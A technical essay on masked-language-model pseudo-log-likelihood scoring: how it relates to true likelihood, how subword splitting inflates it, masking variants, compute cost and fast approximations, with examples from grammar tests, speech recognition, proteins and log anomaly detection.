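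Asadov and colleagues also found an indexing error that is easy to miss when scoring text with such models. Dream's output at each position predicts the next token, as in the left-to-right model it came from, while the output of LLaDA, another masked diffusion model, predicts the token at that position. Reading Dream's output one position off raised the deviation to between 6.9 and 8.3 bits, but the numbers still looked plausible.

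The effect of inconsistency on a detector depends on how far apart the scores are. An error of 0.8 will not hide a token of probability one in a million, whose surprisal is 13.8. Errors of that size could change which of two texts ranks as more unusual if their average surprisals differ by only a few tenths and the errors tend in the same direction throughout a text.

### What PLL measures

Suppose that a model's conditionals are exactly right. PLL still differs from the log-likelihood, and information theory gives the size of the difference. The entropy of a language, H(X), is the average surprisal of a whole text drawn from it:

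H(X) = average of −ln p(X).

The conditional entropy H(Xₜ | X₋ₜ) is the average surprisal of token t when all the others are visible. Adding these up over the positions gives the average negative PLL. *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (2026) defines the dual total correlation, written D(X) here, as the entropy minus that same sum:

D(X) = H(X) − [H(X₁ | X₋₁) + … + H(X_T | X₋T)].

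Rearranging gives

average of −PLL(X) = H(X) − D(X).

Each conditional entropy is the uncertainty about one token that remains when the rest of the text is known. Subtracting the sum of these from the entropy of the whole text gives the dual total correlation, which is information that tokens share. With only two tokens, it equals their mutual information, which is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other.

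By the chain rule, a left-to-right model counts shared information at the earliest token that carries it, which is one reason surprisal tends to be high at the start of a text. PLL leaves this information out, because whenever one of the tokens that carry it is hidden, the model can infer it from the others. If a language had a perplexity of 20 and a pseudo-perplexity of 5, its entropy would be 3.00 nats per token and its dual total correlation 1.39 nats per token, so PLL would leave out nearly half of the information in an average text.

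Zhao and Cai (2026), in *Adaptation to Intrinsic Dependence in Diffusion Language Models*, use this quantity, the dual total correlation, alongside the total correlation, which is the sum of the tokens' separate entropies minus the entropy of the text. The two can differ when a text has more than two tokens. If one coin flip determines all three tokens of a text, the total correlation is 2 ln 2, but the dual total correlation is only ln 2 because it includes the flip's entropy only once, however many tokens repeat the result. Similarly, when a topic shows in fifty words of a document, PLL discounts the information about which topic it is only once.

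The identity holds on average over normal text when the conditional probabilities are exact. A real model's prediction errors raise the average negative PLL above H(X) − D(X). For an individual text, PLL can be higher or lower than the log-likelihood.

### A language of 1,000 fixed pairs

Suppose a language's texts are pairs of tokens, with 1,000 equally likely pairs, and each token occurs in only one pair. The entropy is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. Either token reveals the other, so both conditional entropies are 0. The dual total correlation is therefore also 6.9, which cancels the entire entropy and makes the average PLL 0.

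Two kinds of exception also occur with small probability. One is a rare pair, whose two tokens occur only with each other and which appears once in a million texts. The other is a mismatched pair, which joins the first token of one normal pair to the second token of another. Given either token of a mismatched pair, the probability of the other is one in a million.

| Text | Log-likelihood | PLL |
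|---|---|---|
| Normal pair | ln(1/1,000) = −6.9 | 0 |
| Rare pair | ln(1/1,000,000) = −13.8 | about 0 |
| Mismatched pair | −6.9 − 13.8 = −20.7 | −13.8 − 13.8 = −27.6 |

Log-likelihood separates both the rare pair and the mismatched pair from the normal pairs. PLL separates the mismatched pair but not the rare one, because each token in the rare pair is fully predictable from the other. A PLL detector would have an AUROC of about 0.5 on rare pairs and 1 on mismatched ones.

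Relative to a normal pair, the mismatch lowers log-likelihood by 13.8 and PLL by 27.6. PLL falls twice as much because each token is surprising given the other. In this table, both scores are already lowest for the mismatched pair, so counting the mismatch twice does not help. It matters in longer texts that can be unusual in more than one way. A text made of five rare pairs has a log-likelihood of −69.1 and a PLL of about 0, while one made of four normal pairs and a mismatch has a log-likelihood of −48.4 and a PLL of −27.6. Log-likelihood therefore ranks the text with the rare pairs as more unusual, and PLL ranks the one with the mismatch as more unusual.

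The double count also makes it harder to find the bad token. Both tokens in the mismatched pair have a surprisal of 13.8, although only one may be out of place. A left-to-right model puts all the extra surprisal on the second token, which may not be the one that is out of place.

Whether PLL misses a rare pair of tokens depends on how well the model has learned the pair. A model trained on only one or two examples of it may not predict each token from the other, and will then give the pair a low PLL. A model trained only on benign log entries might therefore flag a rare entry that would score as normal under the exact conditionals. Large pretrained models are more likely to miss unusual inputs, because they have learned many fixed expressions that may never occur in the data an engineer treats as normal.

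### "San Francisco" and "man is"

Salazar and colleagues give a real example of a fixed pair. GPT-2's scores for "San Francisco" appeared earlier, and RoBERTa's are beside them here.

| | GPT-2 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| ln p(San) | −7.749 | |
| ln p(San given Francisco) | | −0.006 |
| ln p(Francisco given San) | −0.944 | −1.000 |
| Total | −8.693 | −1.006 |

RoBERTa's pseudo-perplexity for "San Francisco" is only 1.65, while GPT-2's perplexity is 77. Almost all of the difference comes from "San", which is unlikely at the start of a text but close to certain before "Francisco". The two models give "Francisco" nearly the same probability after "San", at 39% and 37%.

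This is an advantage in speech recognition, because a recogniser should not reject a correct name for being uncommon. Whether it helps detection depends on what the analyst is looking for. An analyst looking for garbled entries does not want alarms about well-formed names. But if the name should not appear in the data at all, its low probability is the evidence of a problem, and PLL discards most of that evidence.

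An example from Torroba Hennigen and Kim shows the double penalty in an ordinary phrase. In a sentence that begins "The man is at the casino", they hid "man" and "is" separately and together. With "man" visible, BERT gave "is" a probability of about 0.02 and "was" about 0.33, or 16 times as much. With the verb visible, the probability of "man" was 0.00002 before "is" and 0.03 before "was". Multiplying the two conditionals makes "man was" about 25,000 times as likely as "man is". With both words hidden, BERT gave "man is" a probability of about 0.2%, far more than its share under normalised PLL. A detector that used PLL could therefore wrongly flag a sentence because of its tense.

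### Success on grammar tests

Much of PLL's reputation comes from its results on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences. In most pairs, the sentences differ by a single word that makes one of them ungrammatical, and a model succeeds when it gives the acceptable sentence the higher score. Salazar and colleagues published these results in the early years of both kinds of model, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

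| Scorer | Score used | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (345 million parameters) | Log-likelihood | 82.6% |
| BERT base | PLL | 84.2% |
| BERT large | PLL | 84.8% |
| RoBERTa large | PLL | 86.5% |
| Humans | | 88.6% |

BERT base beat GPT-2 with a third of the parameters and less than half the training text. In one pair, BERT correctly preferred "The pamphlets about Winston Churchill have resembled those photographs" to the same sentence with "has", while GPT-2 preferred "has". BERT can use the words on both sides of the verb to predict it, while GPT-2 can use only the words before it, which end with the singular "Winston Churchill". RoBERTa's largest gains, around 10 points, were on a few constructions such as questions that move a word out of a clause. The masked models did consistently worse than GPT-2 on quantifiers such as "every" and "few".

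Choosing between two versions of a sentence is much easier than detecting an unusual input. Both versions have the same topic, style and vocabulary, and nearly always the same length, so the effects of these on the score largely cancel. A detector has to compare every input with unrelated normal texts using a single threshold, so these effects don't cancel. The speech-recognition results have the same limitation, since all the candidates are transcripts of one recording.

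Salazar and colleagues do report one result that is closer to detection. BERT base had a pseudo-perplexity of 111.2 across all the unacceptable sentences and 59.2 across the acceptable ones. The gap is large for a change of about one word per sentence. But these are averages over two sets with matching content, and they don't show how much the scores of individual sentences overlap.

PLL is also best suited to detecting grammatical errors, because the wrong word conflicts with the words around it. Many out-of-distribution inputs contain no such conflict. A restaurant review sent to a classifier of news headlines may be grammatical, and so may an intruder's command in a system log. In the language of fixed pairs, PLL would always score a normal pair higher than the same pair with one token swapped, which is 100% accuracy on a BLiMP-style test, but it would do no better than guessing at detecting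 the rare pairs.

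## Words split into several tokens

RoBERTa assigns a high probability to a masked "San" when the next word is "Francisco". Similarly, when the tokenizer splits a word into several tokens, the visible tokens make the masked one easier to predict. The effect can be stronger within a word, because some pieces of a rare word occur in hardly any other word.

A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary, made up mostly of strings that are frequent in some large body of text. Common words have their own entries. The tokenizer builds other words from shorter entries, so it tends to split rare words. For example, BERT's tokenizer splits "souvenir" into "so", "##uven" and "##ir", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word.

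Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, use this word to show a flaw in PLL. A traveler can lose many things, so the last word of "The traveler lost the souvenir" should be fairly surprising. But PLL masks one token at a time. When "##uven" and "##ir" are visible, almost nothing except "so" can come first, and the other two tokens are about as easy to guess. PLL therefore scores the word as too predictable, because the model only has to complete its spelling.

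### Three ways to hide a word

Kauf and Ivanova compare the original PLL with two variants that hide more of the word. Let x be the sentence and w₁ … w_k the pieces of one of its words. Each score is a sum over every piece wⱼ of every word:

original PLL = sum of ln p(wⱼ | x without wⱼ)

PLL-word-l2r = sum of ln p(wⱼ | x without wⱼ … w_k)

PLL-whole-word = sum of ln p(wⱼ | x without w₁ … w_k).

PLL-word-l2r (for "left to right") hides the target piece and the later pieces of the same word. PLL-whole-word hides every piece of the word when predicting any of them. Both leave all other words visible, and a single-token word gets the same score from all three methods. The table shows which pieces of "souvenir" remain visible at each step, with invented probabilities.

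| Piece to predict | Original PLL | PLL-word-l2r | PLL-whole-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| so | ##uven, ##ir visible: 0.99 | none visible: 0.004 | none visible: 0.004 |
| ##uven | so, ##ir visible: 0.99 | so visible: 0.25 | none visible: 0.001 |
| ##ir | so, ##uven visible: 0.99 | so, ##uven visible: 0.99 | none visible: 0.005 |
| Sum of logarithms | −0.03 | −6.92 | −17.73 |

PLL-word-l2r applies the chain rule inside the word. If the model's conditional probabilities are consistent with each other, the result is the log of the joint probability of the three pieces given the rest of the sentence, which here is about one in a thousand. The original PLL overestimates this probability at 97%. PLL-whole-word underestimates it at two in a hundred million, because it treats the pieces as independent and so counts the word's rarity three times.

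PLL-word-l2r does not correct for information shared between separate words, so "San" still gets its probability from "Francisco". The number of masks also fixes how many tokens the model fills in, which rules out many alternatives in advance. Kauf and Ivanova acknowledge this second limit.

### Length, frequency and agreement with GPT-2

Kauf and Ivanova tested the scores on 782 pairs of short sentences, with one sentence in each pair describing a plausible event and the other an implausible one. They chose this set because it contains many split words. BERT's tokenizer splits 19.6% of the words and GPT-2's splits 40.3%, compared with 8% and about 25% in two larger collections, one of audiobook transcripts and one of general English.

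They first checked that longer sentences get lower scores, as they should on average when each token adds its own surprisal. Under the original PLL the relation ran backwards, and BERT base found sentences with more tokens *less* surprising in total. All the sentences have five to seven words, so much of the variation in token count must come from splitting. Both variants restored the expected direction, which GPT-2 also showed. (Salazar and colleagues had found negative PLL growing steadily with length, but over texts whose lengths varied far more.)

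The word-frequency test scored single words in the neutral sentence "My word is …" and compared each score with the word's count in Google's collection of scanned books. A common word should score higher than a rare one. The original PLL greatly overrated rare words. PLL-word-l2r followed frequency much more closely. PLL-whole-word did slightly worse than PLL-word-l2r, probably because it penalises split words too heavily.

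The last comparison correlated each score with GPT-2's log-likelihoods for the same sentences. The correlation was very low for the original PLL and much higher for both variants, with PLL-word-l2r slightly higher than the other. All three patterns held for larger models and for the two larger collections, though more weakly, as one would expect where fewer words are split. Agreement with GPT-2 is a limited test because GPT-2 makes errors too, but a sentence score that barely correlates with a left-to-right likelihood is hard to defend as a substitute for one.

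The choice of score mattered less on BLiMP, the test of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The table gives the percentage of correct choices and adds a fourth score, PLL-sentence-l2r, which hides the target and everything after it.

| Model | Original PLL | PLL-word-l2r | PLL-whole-word | PLL-sentence-l2r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 84.2 | 84.7 | 83.1 | 58.7 |
| BERT large | 84.8 | 85.0 | 82.6 | 59.8 |
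| RoBERTa base | 85.4 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 79.3 |
| RoBERTa large | 86.5 | 87.5 | 85.9 | 80.4 |

PLL-word-l2r scores highest for every model, by 0.2 to 1.3 points. Small gains are expected because the two sentences in a pair share most of their words, and so most of the inflation. PLL-whole-word has its largest drop on subject-verb agreement, where BERT large falls from 91.9% to 86.7%. That would happen if the correct verb form is sometimes split and the wrong one is not.

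PLL-sentence-l2r, in the fourth column, has the form of the chain rule, so its terms multiply to a proper probability for a text of known length. However, BERT's predictions under this score are close to random, because BERT was almost never trained on sentences with the whole right side missing.

### Where word boundaries are the wrong unit

Not every test favours PLL-word-l2r. Samuel (2024), in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, found the same inflation in DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT with 1.5 billion parameters. Its tokenizer cuts "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious" into nine pieces, and the word gets a PLL of −2.1, while the everyday word "super" gets −9.6. In natural logarithms that makes the nonsense word about 1,800 times as likely. (Samuel puts the gap at seven orders of magnitude, which would fit base-10 logarithms.)

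Samuel's remedy is to mask the target token and the next two tokens, regardless of word boundaries. He compared the options on ReCoRD, a reading test in which the model picks the name that fills a gap in a sentence about a news story.

| Score | Exact matches on ReCoRD |
|---|---|
| Original PLL | 80.9% |
| Target and next token hidden | 86.0% |
| Target and next two hidden | 87.1% |
| Target and next three hidden | 86.9% |
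| PLL-word-l2r | 78.2% |
| PLL-whole-word | 75.8% |
| Everything to the right hidden | 77.2% |

Both word-level scores did worse than the PLL they were meant to correct. This is probably because the candidate names have different numbers of words, though Samuel does not test this. In his example, "Stephan Siegrist" competes with "Voringsfossen". PLL-word-l2r removes the inflation within a long single word but not between a first name and a surname, so it may favour names of several words. Hiding a fixed run of tokens reduces the inflation in both cases. A run of three may also suit DeBERTa, because its training hid runs of up to three tokens.

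*Dual-objective Language Models* also hides a fixed run of either one or six tokens, and keeps whichever does better on each task. It justifies the longer run by saying that a single mask could underestimate the likelihood of split words, but Kauf and Ivanova measured the opposite, as did Samuel. Picking the better setting for each task also requires labelled answers, which an engineer with only normal data doesn't have.

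A cleaner solution is a model that predicts whole words. Kauf and Ivanova suggested estimating the joint probability of a word's tokens. A model in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) does something similar by outputting the probability of a masked word as a unit, so its PLL is a sum over words. The standard evaluation for BabyLM, a contest for models trained on small amounts of text, still masks one token at a time.

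### What the inflation does to a detector

None of these experiments tested the detection of unusual inputs, so the effect on detection is an inference. Text from an unfamiliar domain tends to contain more words that the tokenizer splits. The original PLL scores those words too high, so its errors should be largest on the inputs a detector is meant to flag. Because the error varies between inputs, it can reorder the scores and change AUROC, which a constant error would not do.

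A line of ten one-token words, each with a surprisal of 1.5, has a pseudo-perplexity of exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5. We then replace one word with "souvenir", using the invented probabilities above and keeping the other surprisals the same.

| Score of the new line | Total surprisal | Divided by 12 tokens | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PLL | 13.53 | 1.13 | 3.1 |
| PLL-word-l2r | 20.42 | 1.70 | 5.5 |
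| PLL-whole-word | 31.23 | 2.60 | 13.5 |

The original PLL rates the line as more normal with the rare word than without it, because the word adds almost nothing to the total but adds three tokens to the divisor. PLL-word-l2r puts the two lines in the right order, but dividing by the number of tokens still dilutes the signal; dividing by the ten words instead would give 7.7. PLL-whole-word separates the lines most widely. Its exaggeration makes it a worse estimate of probability, but might help a detector if the analyst wants to find rare words, and might hurt if normal text is full of harmless names and codes.

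Logs are a hard case because a file path or memory address can run to dozens of tokens with no clear word boundary. Pospieszny and colleagues avoid much of the problem by replacing paths, addresses and decimal numbers with generic words before scoring. This removes many of the strings a tokenizer would split, but also any evidence they held, such as an intruder's unusual path. For the split words that remain, their random masking of 15% of tokens does little to stop the model from predicting a masked piece from the rest of its word. When one piece of a three-piece word is masked, the other two are both visible about 72% of the time.

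Nobody appears to have published AUROCs comparing the three masking rules on out-of-distribution text. The nearest work on detection, *An Annotated Dataset of Errors in Premodern Greek* (Brooks, Haubold and colleagues, 2024), concerns copying errors. Brooks and colleagues suspected that word pieces suit this task badly, since one wrong letter can change how a word splits, so they trained character-level models as well as word-piece models. One of their scores divides the probability of the most likely alternative within one letter of the written word by the probability of the word itself, so a high score suggests that a similar word fits better. The best BERT detector reached an AUROC of 0.67 on printers' errors and 0.57 on scribes' errors. These figures are for the best of several models and scores, so they do not isolate the effect of splitting.

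### Two scores for cardiology text

*CardioLM* (Danu, Rodríguez-Ortega and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence. To build cardiology models for seven European languages, the researchers further trained an existing masked model for each language on medical text. They then measured the change in pseudo-perplexity on 94 fictional patient cases, each available in all seven languages. They scored every document with both the original PLL and PLL-word-l2r, because they expected word splitting to artificially lower pseudo-perplexity under the original PLL. They also separately scored medical terms, which another model had located. These are the models' median pseudo-perplexities before the extra training.

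| Language | Whole documents: original PLL | Whole documents: PLL-word-l2r | Medical terms: original PLL | Medical terms: PLL-word-l2r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 22.7 | 56.5 | 4.9 | 38.9 |
| Dutch | 30.7 | 44.7 | 24.9 | 65.2 |
| English | 16.1 | 29.8 | 2.4 | 12.8 |
| Italian | 4.9 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 15.5 |
| Romanian | 5.4 | 15.4 | 4.6 | 40.1 |
| Spanish | 33.7 | 27.9 | 6.7 | 14.2 |
| Swedish | 31.3 | 49.2 | 101 | 209 |

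In every language, the ratio between the two scores is larger on medical terms than on whole documents, as expected if the original PLL inflates the scores of split words. In Romanian, the ratio is 2.8 on documents and 8.8 on medical terms. In Dutch, Italian and Romanian, the median scores show medical terms as easier to predict than the documents around them under the original PLL, but harder under PLL-word-l2r. By geometric mean, the terms are harder under both scores in these three languages. The two programs were written independently and may differ in more than masking. The Spanish results suggest that they do, because the documents are easier to predict under PLL-word-l2r, and hiding more of each word should not normally have that effect.

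Danu and colleagues warn of another distortion, which masking more pieces does not fix. A general model may put nearly all its probability on one common word, while a specialised model spreads it over several plausible medical terms. When the common word is correct, the general model gets the lower pseudo-perplexity even though it is the weaker model of medical text. This effect should average out over enough representative text, because correct probabilities give the lowest average surprisal. It may not in a short text or one made up mostly of ordinary words, so they scored medical terms separately.

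In their Dutch results, the choice of score changed which model did better on whole documents. With the original PLL, a general Dutch model had a lower (better) pseudo-perplexity than the cardiology model, 6.4 against 6.8. With PLL-word-l2r, the cardiology model did better, at 9.8 against 12.7. On medical terms, the cardiology model did better with both scores. The extra training cut pseudo-perplexity by up to a factor of eight but brought little practical benefit, changing accuracy at marking diseases, drugs, symptoms and procedures by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

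### Languages with long words

Kauf and Ivanova tested only English and doubt that their results carry over to agglutinative languages, which build long words from many meaningful parts. Words in these languages are normally split, so a split is much weaker evidence that a word is rare. *Can Perplexity Predict Fine-tuning Performance?* (2024) shows a related effect in left-to-right models of Nepali. Tokenizers that cut words into meaningful parts gave much lower perplexities than others, largely because the models could predict almost half of the resulting tokens with great confidence. The lower perplexity did not mean that the models understood the language better.

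Scores divided by the number of characters can be compared across tokenizers, but they still depend on the tokenizer. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) studies languages in which one word can carry the content of an English sentence. For models of Central Alaskan Yup'ik trained only on the New Testament, perplexity per character ranged from 2.89 to 3.74 depending on the tokenizer.

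If a sentence in these languages consists of two or three very long words, PLL-word-l2r hides much of the sentence when scoring each early piece of a word. It then comes close to PLL-sentence-l2r, with which BERT base scored only 58.7% on BLiMP. Hiding fewer pieces inflates the scores again. A short fixed run of masks, as in Samuel's method, may be a better compromise for such sentences, but his results are for English names.

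## What each score costs to compute

A left-to-right model scores a whole text in one forward pass, while PLL takes one pass per token. PLL-word-l2r and Samuel's run of three masks take as many passes as PLL. PLL-whole-word takes only one pass per word, because all of a word's tokens are masked in the same copy of the text. For masked diffusion models, *DUEL* (2026) counts one pass per random sample for the ELBO and about one per token for an exact likelihood.

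The extra passes can make speech recognition more accurate. Udagawa, Suzuki and colleagues (2022), in *Effect and Analysis of Large-scale Language Model Rescoring on Competitive ASR Systems*, rescored the candidate transcripts of a strong recogniser for telephone speech. With extra training on conversations and neighbouring utterances as context, masked models cut the share of wrong words on the harder test set from 8.9% to as little as 8.3%. GPT-2 did not reduce errors by even 0.1 points on either test set. But if a recording has 100 candidates of 20 tokens each, scoring them takes 100 passes with GPT-2 and 2,000 with BERT, so speech researchers have worked hard to find faster methods.

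### A 512-token text

A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. For a model with 110 million parameters, the size of BERT base, and a text of 512 tokens, that gives

left to right: 2 × 110,000,000 × 512 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹¹ operations

PLL: 512 passes of the same size ≈ 5.8 × 10¹³ operations.

A processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would score a million such texts in 19 minutes from left to right and in 6.7 days by PLL. A million log entries of 30 tokens each would take about one minute from left to right and 33 minutes by PLL.

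The rule slightly overstates how much computation PLL needs. Each masked copy needs a prediction over the vocabulary at only one position. The vocabulary table used for these predictions holds about 23 million of BERT base's 110 million parameters, so skipping the predictions at the other positions reduces the computation by about a fifth.

Masked pseudo-likelihood takes one pass per token, so scoring a 512-token input with a 110-million-parameter BERT takes about as much compute as one pass of a left-to-right model with 512 times as many parameters, or about 56 billion. For a 30-token log entry, the equivalent model has 3.3 billion. Comparisons between BERT and a GPT-2 of similar size, like those of Salazar and colleagues, hold the number of parameters roughly equal but not the compute used for scoring.

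### How cost grows with length

These figures exclude attention, in which every layer compares each token with all the others. BERT base has 12 layers and represents each token by 768 numbers, so attention adds about 4 × 12 × 768 × T² operations per pass. At 512 tokens, this is 9.7 × 10⁹ operations, an increase of 9% over the figure without attention. In a model of the same shape that accepted longer texts, attention would require as many operations as everything else at about 6,000 tokens.

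According to McCarter, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) in *How to make the most of your masked language model*, the compute needed for long sequences grows with the square of the length for a left-to-right likelihood and with the cube for a masked pseudo-likelihood. Doubling the length of a short text roughly doubles the compute for the left-to-right likelihood and quadruples it for the pseudo-likelihood. For a very long text, doubling the length multiplies the compute by nearly four and nearly eight, respectively.

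Including earlier log entries as context widens the difference in computation. A left-to-right model can store its internal results for those entries, because later tokens never change them. It then processes only the tokens of each new entry. In a masked model, every token can affect every other, so the model has to process the context again for each masked copy.

### Total work and waiting time

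The masked copies do not depend on each other, so a program can run them in parallel, as Salazar and colleagues note. This shortens the wait for a score without reducing the total computation. A single processor may handle several short copies almost as quickly as one, until it reaches its capacity. A 512-token text requires 512 copies, or 262,144 tokens in all, which may not fit in memory at once.

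*Contextualizing Biological Language Models across Modalities via Logit-Space Contrastive Alignment* (2026) gives timings for a protein model with 150 million parameters on an Nvidia H100 processor. For a protein of 450 amino acids, one unmasked pass takes 4.55 milliseconds, and masking each position separately takes 2,047.5 milliseconds. The second figure is exactly 450 times the first, as it would be if the passes ran one after another, so running them in batches would probably be faster. An engineer who needs a quick score for one document could avoid much of the extra wait by batching. A detector on a busy log stream already has enough entries to fill its processors, so its speed depends on the total amount of computation.

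### Scoring a random sample of positions

PLL is a sum, and a sample can estimate a sum. Lin and Jabri give the per-token form: draw K positions at random, mask each in its own pass, and average the K log-probabilities. Write sₜ for ln p(xₜ | x₋ₜ). Multiplying the average by the length gives

estimated PLL = (T / K) × (sum of s over the K sampled positions).

The estimate is unbiased because the expected log-probability at a uniformly drawn position is PLL/T. For example, the three masked surprisals for "disk check passed" were 0.511, 0.105 and 0.223. Sampling one position and multiplying its log-probability by 3 gives −1.53, −0.32 or −0.67, which average to the exact PLL of −0.84.

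How far a single estimate strays depends on how much the log-probabilities vary within the text. If σ² is their variance over the T positions, then

variance of estimated PLL = (T² σ² / K) × (T − K) / (T − 1)

when no position repeats. With independent draws, which may repeat, the last factor drops out. Here is the standard error per token for a 512-token text, assuming σ = 2.

| Passes (K) | Standard error per token | Typical error in pseudo-perplexity |
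|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.70 | factor of 2.0 |
| 32 | 0.34 | factor of 1.4 |
| 128 | 0.15 | factor of 1.2 |
| 512 | 0 | none |

Halving the error takes roughly four times as many passes. The PLL estimate is unbiased, but exponentiating it introduces bias, so estimated pseudo-perplexities are too high on average. A sample can also miss a single odd token, because it includes each token with probability K/T.

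All K positions can also be masked in the same pass. *g-DPO* (2025) does something similar when training protein models on pairs of related proteins, masking every position where the two differ and predicting them all in one pass. This treats the masked positions as independent given the visible ones, and the error grows in proportion to the number of masks. The same is true of the random 15% masking that Pospieszny and colleagues use for log lines. Each prediction has less context than in PLL, so the average surprisal tends to be higher. Averaging over more passes removes the sampling noise, but the result converges on a different score from PLL.

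### A network trained to predict PLL

Salazar and colleagues proposed running the masked passes only during training. They used a BERT already adapted to the text corpus that accompanies LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, to compute PLLs for sentences from that corpus. They then trained a copy of the model to predict each sentence's PLL from the unmasked sentence, using the output at BERT's opening marker and minimising the squared difference from the true PLL. The trained network scores a new sentence in one pass, without computing probabilities over the vocabulary.

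They tested it by rescoring a recogniser's candidate transcripts. The figures are percentages of words wrong on LibriSpeech's development recordings.

| Score | Passes per candidate | Clear recordings (dev-clean) | Harder recordings (dev-other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 0 | 7.17 | 19.79 |
| PLL with masks | One per token | 4.37 | 15.17 |
| Network trained to predict PLL | 1 | 4.61 | 15.53 |
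| BERT with masks left out | 1 | 5.79 | 18.07 |

The trained network kept over 90% of the improvement from full PLL on both sets. Leaving out the masks kept about half of it on the clear recordings and 37% on the harder ones. Scoring without masks probably helped at all because, in BERT's training, a fifth of the tokens chosen for prediction stay visible or are replaced with random words.

*RescoreBERT* (2022) builds on this method by adding a stage that trains the network directly to reduce the recogniser's word errors. After this stage, the network's output no longer estimates PLL. *Distillation Strategies for Discriminative Speech Recognition Rescoring* (2023) describes a version for live speech, in which a network of 5 million parameters learns to predict a larger network's PLLs. The small network needs about a twentieth as much computation per token as one BERT base pass.

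The speech results are only mildly encouraging for detecting unusual inputs. A network trained on the PLLs of normal text has to extrapolate to unusual inputs, and its training doesn't ensure that it will give them low scores. An engineer could check this by comparing the network's scores with the full PLLs for a few hundred inputs, including some deliberately corrupted ones. The network also returns only a single total, which doesn't show which token is unusual.

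### One Fell Swoop

*Pseudo-perplexity in One Fell Swoop for Protein Fitness Estimation* (Kantroo, Wagner and Machta, 2024) predicts the masked probabilities at every position instead of their sum. The method starts from ESM2, a masked protein model with 650 million parameters, whose tokens are the 20 amino acids. After an unmasked pass, ESM2 represents each amino acid by 1,280 numbers. These contain information about the amino acid and its surroundings, and Kantroo and colleagues hypothesized that a small network could use them to recover the probabilities ESM2 would have predicted if that amino acid had been masked.

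They trained it in three steps:

1. Take proteins shorter than 700 amino acids from a public database, group similar ones, and keep one from each group. Leave out any that closely resemble the test proteins.
2. Mask each position of each protein in turn and record ESM2's 20 probabilities there. This step needs the full number of passes, but only once.
3. Train eight small networks, used together, to produce those probabilities from the unmasked representation at the same position.

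Scoring a new protein then takes one pass of ESM2 and a much cheaper run of the small networks.

The test was ProteinGym, a collection of laboratory experiments that measure how mutations change a protein's function. Its score is the rank correlation between a model's ordering of the mutants and the laboratory's, with 1 for perfect agreement. The usual way to apply a masked model to it is a rule called masked marginals. For mutants with substituted amino acids, the rule masks all the changed positions at once and adds up

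ln p(new amino acid) − ln p(original amino acid)

over those positions. This also takes one pass, but it needs an original of the same length for comparison.

| Model and score | Substitutions | Insertions and deletions |
|---|---|---|
| ESM2, masked marginals | 0.430 | Not applicable |
| ESM2, One Fell Swoop | 0.403 | 0.574 |
| ProGen2 (medium), left-to-right likelihood | 0.388 | 0.503 |

Estimating pseudo-perplexity instead of computing it exactly seems to explain little of the gap between 0.430 and 0.403. Kantroo and colleagues also computed the true pseudo-perplexity for 61 of the smaller experiments, and it did only slightly better than their estimate. Earlier work also found that true pseudo-perplexity does worse than masked marginals on substitutions. The 0.574 result was the best at the time among comparable models trained on sequences alone. However, 55 of the 66 experiments with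 insertions and deletions measured stability, which is also where the method did best on substitutions.

A detector can't use masked marginals unless it has an original version of each input. One Fell Swoop doesn't need one, but its success on proteins may not carry over to text. Kantroo and colleagues suspect that having only 20 amino acids made the networks' task easier, and a text model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Full masking would not fix another problem they found: pseudo-perplexity can stay low for nonsensical proteins full of imperfect repeats, because each repeat helps the model predict the others.

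### Recovering the masked prediction by formula

Gordon, Lu and Abbeel (2025), in *Protein Language Model Fitness Is a Matter of Preference*, avoid the extra training by working backwards from BERT's own. BERT's training picks 15% of tokens for prediction. It masks 80% of these, replaces 10% with random tokens and leaves 10% unchanged. A visible token that the model has to predict is therefore as likely to be the original as a random replacement. If it is the original, the right answer is the token itself. If it is random, it carries no information, and the prediction should match the masked one. With u for the probability the model gives to the visible token and p for the masked probability,

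u = ½ + ½p, and so p = 2u − 1.

A token with u = 0.95 gets a masked probability of 0.90, and one with u = 0.55 gets 0.10. When u is below 0.5, the formula gives a negative number, which Gordon and colleagues replace with 0.001. On 7,545 varied proteins, the resulting score had a rank correlation of 0.923 with true PLL under ESM2.

That replacement value means that no token can have a surprisal above 6.9, so a token with a masked probability of one in a million looks no worse than one with one in a thousand. The derivation has a deeper problem for text. It gives the original and the replacement equal weight whatever the token is, but a token that fits its surroundings is more likely to be the original. If random replacements are uniform over V tokens, Bayes' rule puts the probability that a visible token is the original at

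p / (p + 1/V).

This is exactly one half with 20 amino acids and p = 0.05, but 0.968 with a vocabulary of 30,000 and p = 0.001. In the second case, an ideal text model would give the visible token u ≈ 0.968, and the formula would return a masked probability of 0.94, which is a surprisal of 0.07 instead of the true 6.9. The close agreement on proteins is therefore weak evidence that the formula would work on text.

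*Breaking Diffusion* (2026) addresses the same problem by using a text diffusion model to score a finished text in one pass, correcting for the evidence that each visible token provides about itself. For an ideal predictor, this score approaches PLL as the noise level assumed for the text goes to zero. At the noise levels used in practice, the model treats the other tokens as noisy observations, so the score is a smoothed version of PLL.

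Masking makes little difference in some comparisons. When *Contextualizing Biological Language Models across Modalities via Logit-Space Contrastive Alignment* ranks single substitutions in a protein, its scores correlate with the laboratory results at 0.313 from the unmasked pass and 0.312 from full masking. In that test the visible token is always the original amino acid, so it has the same influence on the score of every substitute at a given position. A detector, however, has to score the visible tokens themselves, and how much a token influences its own prediction varies between tokens.

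### Reusing predictions for near-copies

Many log lines differ from a common template in only one field. McCarter and colleagues use a similar pattern in antibody design, where they score every protein that differs from a starting protein by one amino acid. They mask each position of the starting protein in turn and store all the predictions. To approximate the PLL of a variant, they look up the stored log-probability of each of its amino acids. This takes T passes for the starting protein and none for its variants. The approximation ignores how the new amino acid would change the predictions at other positions.

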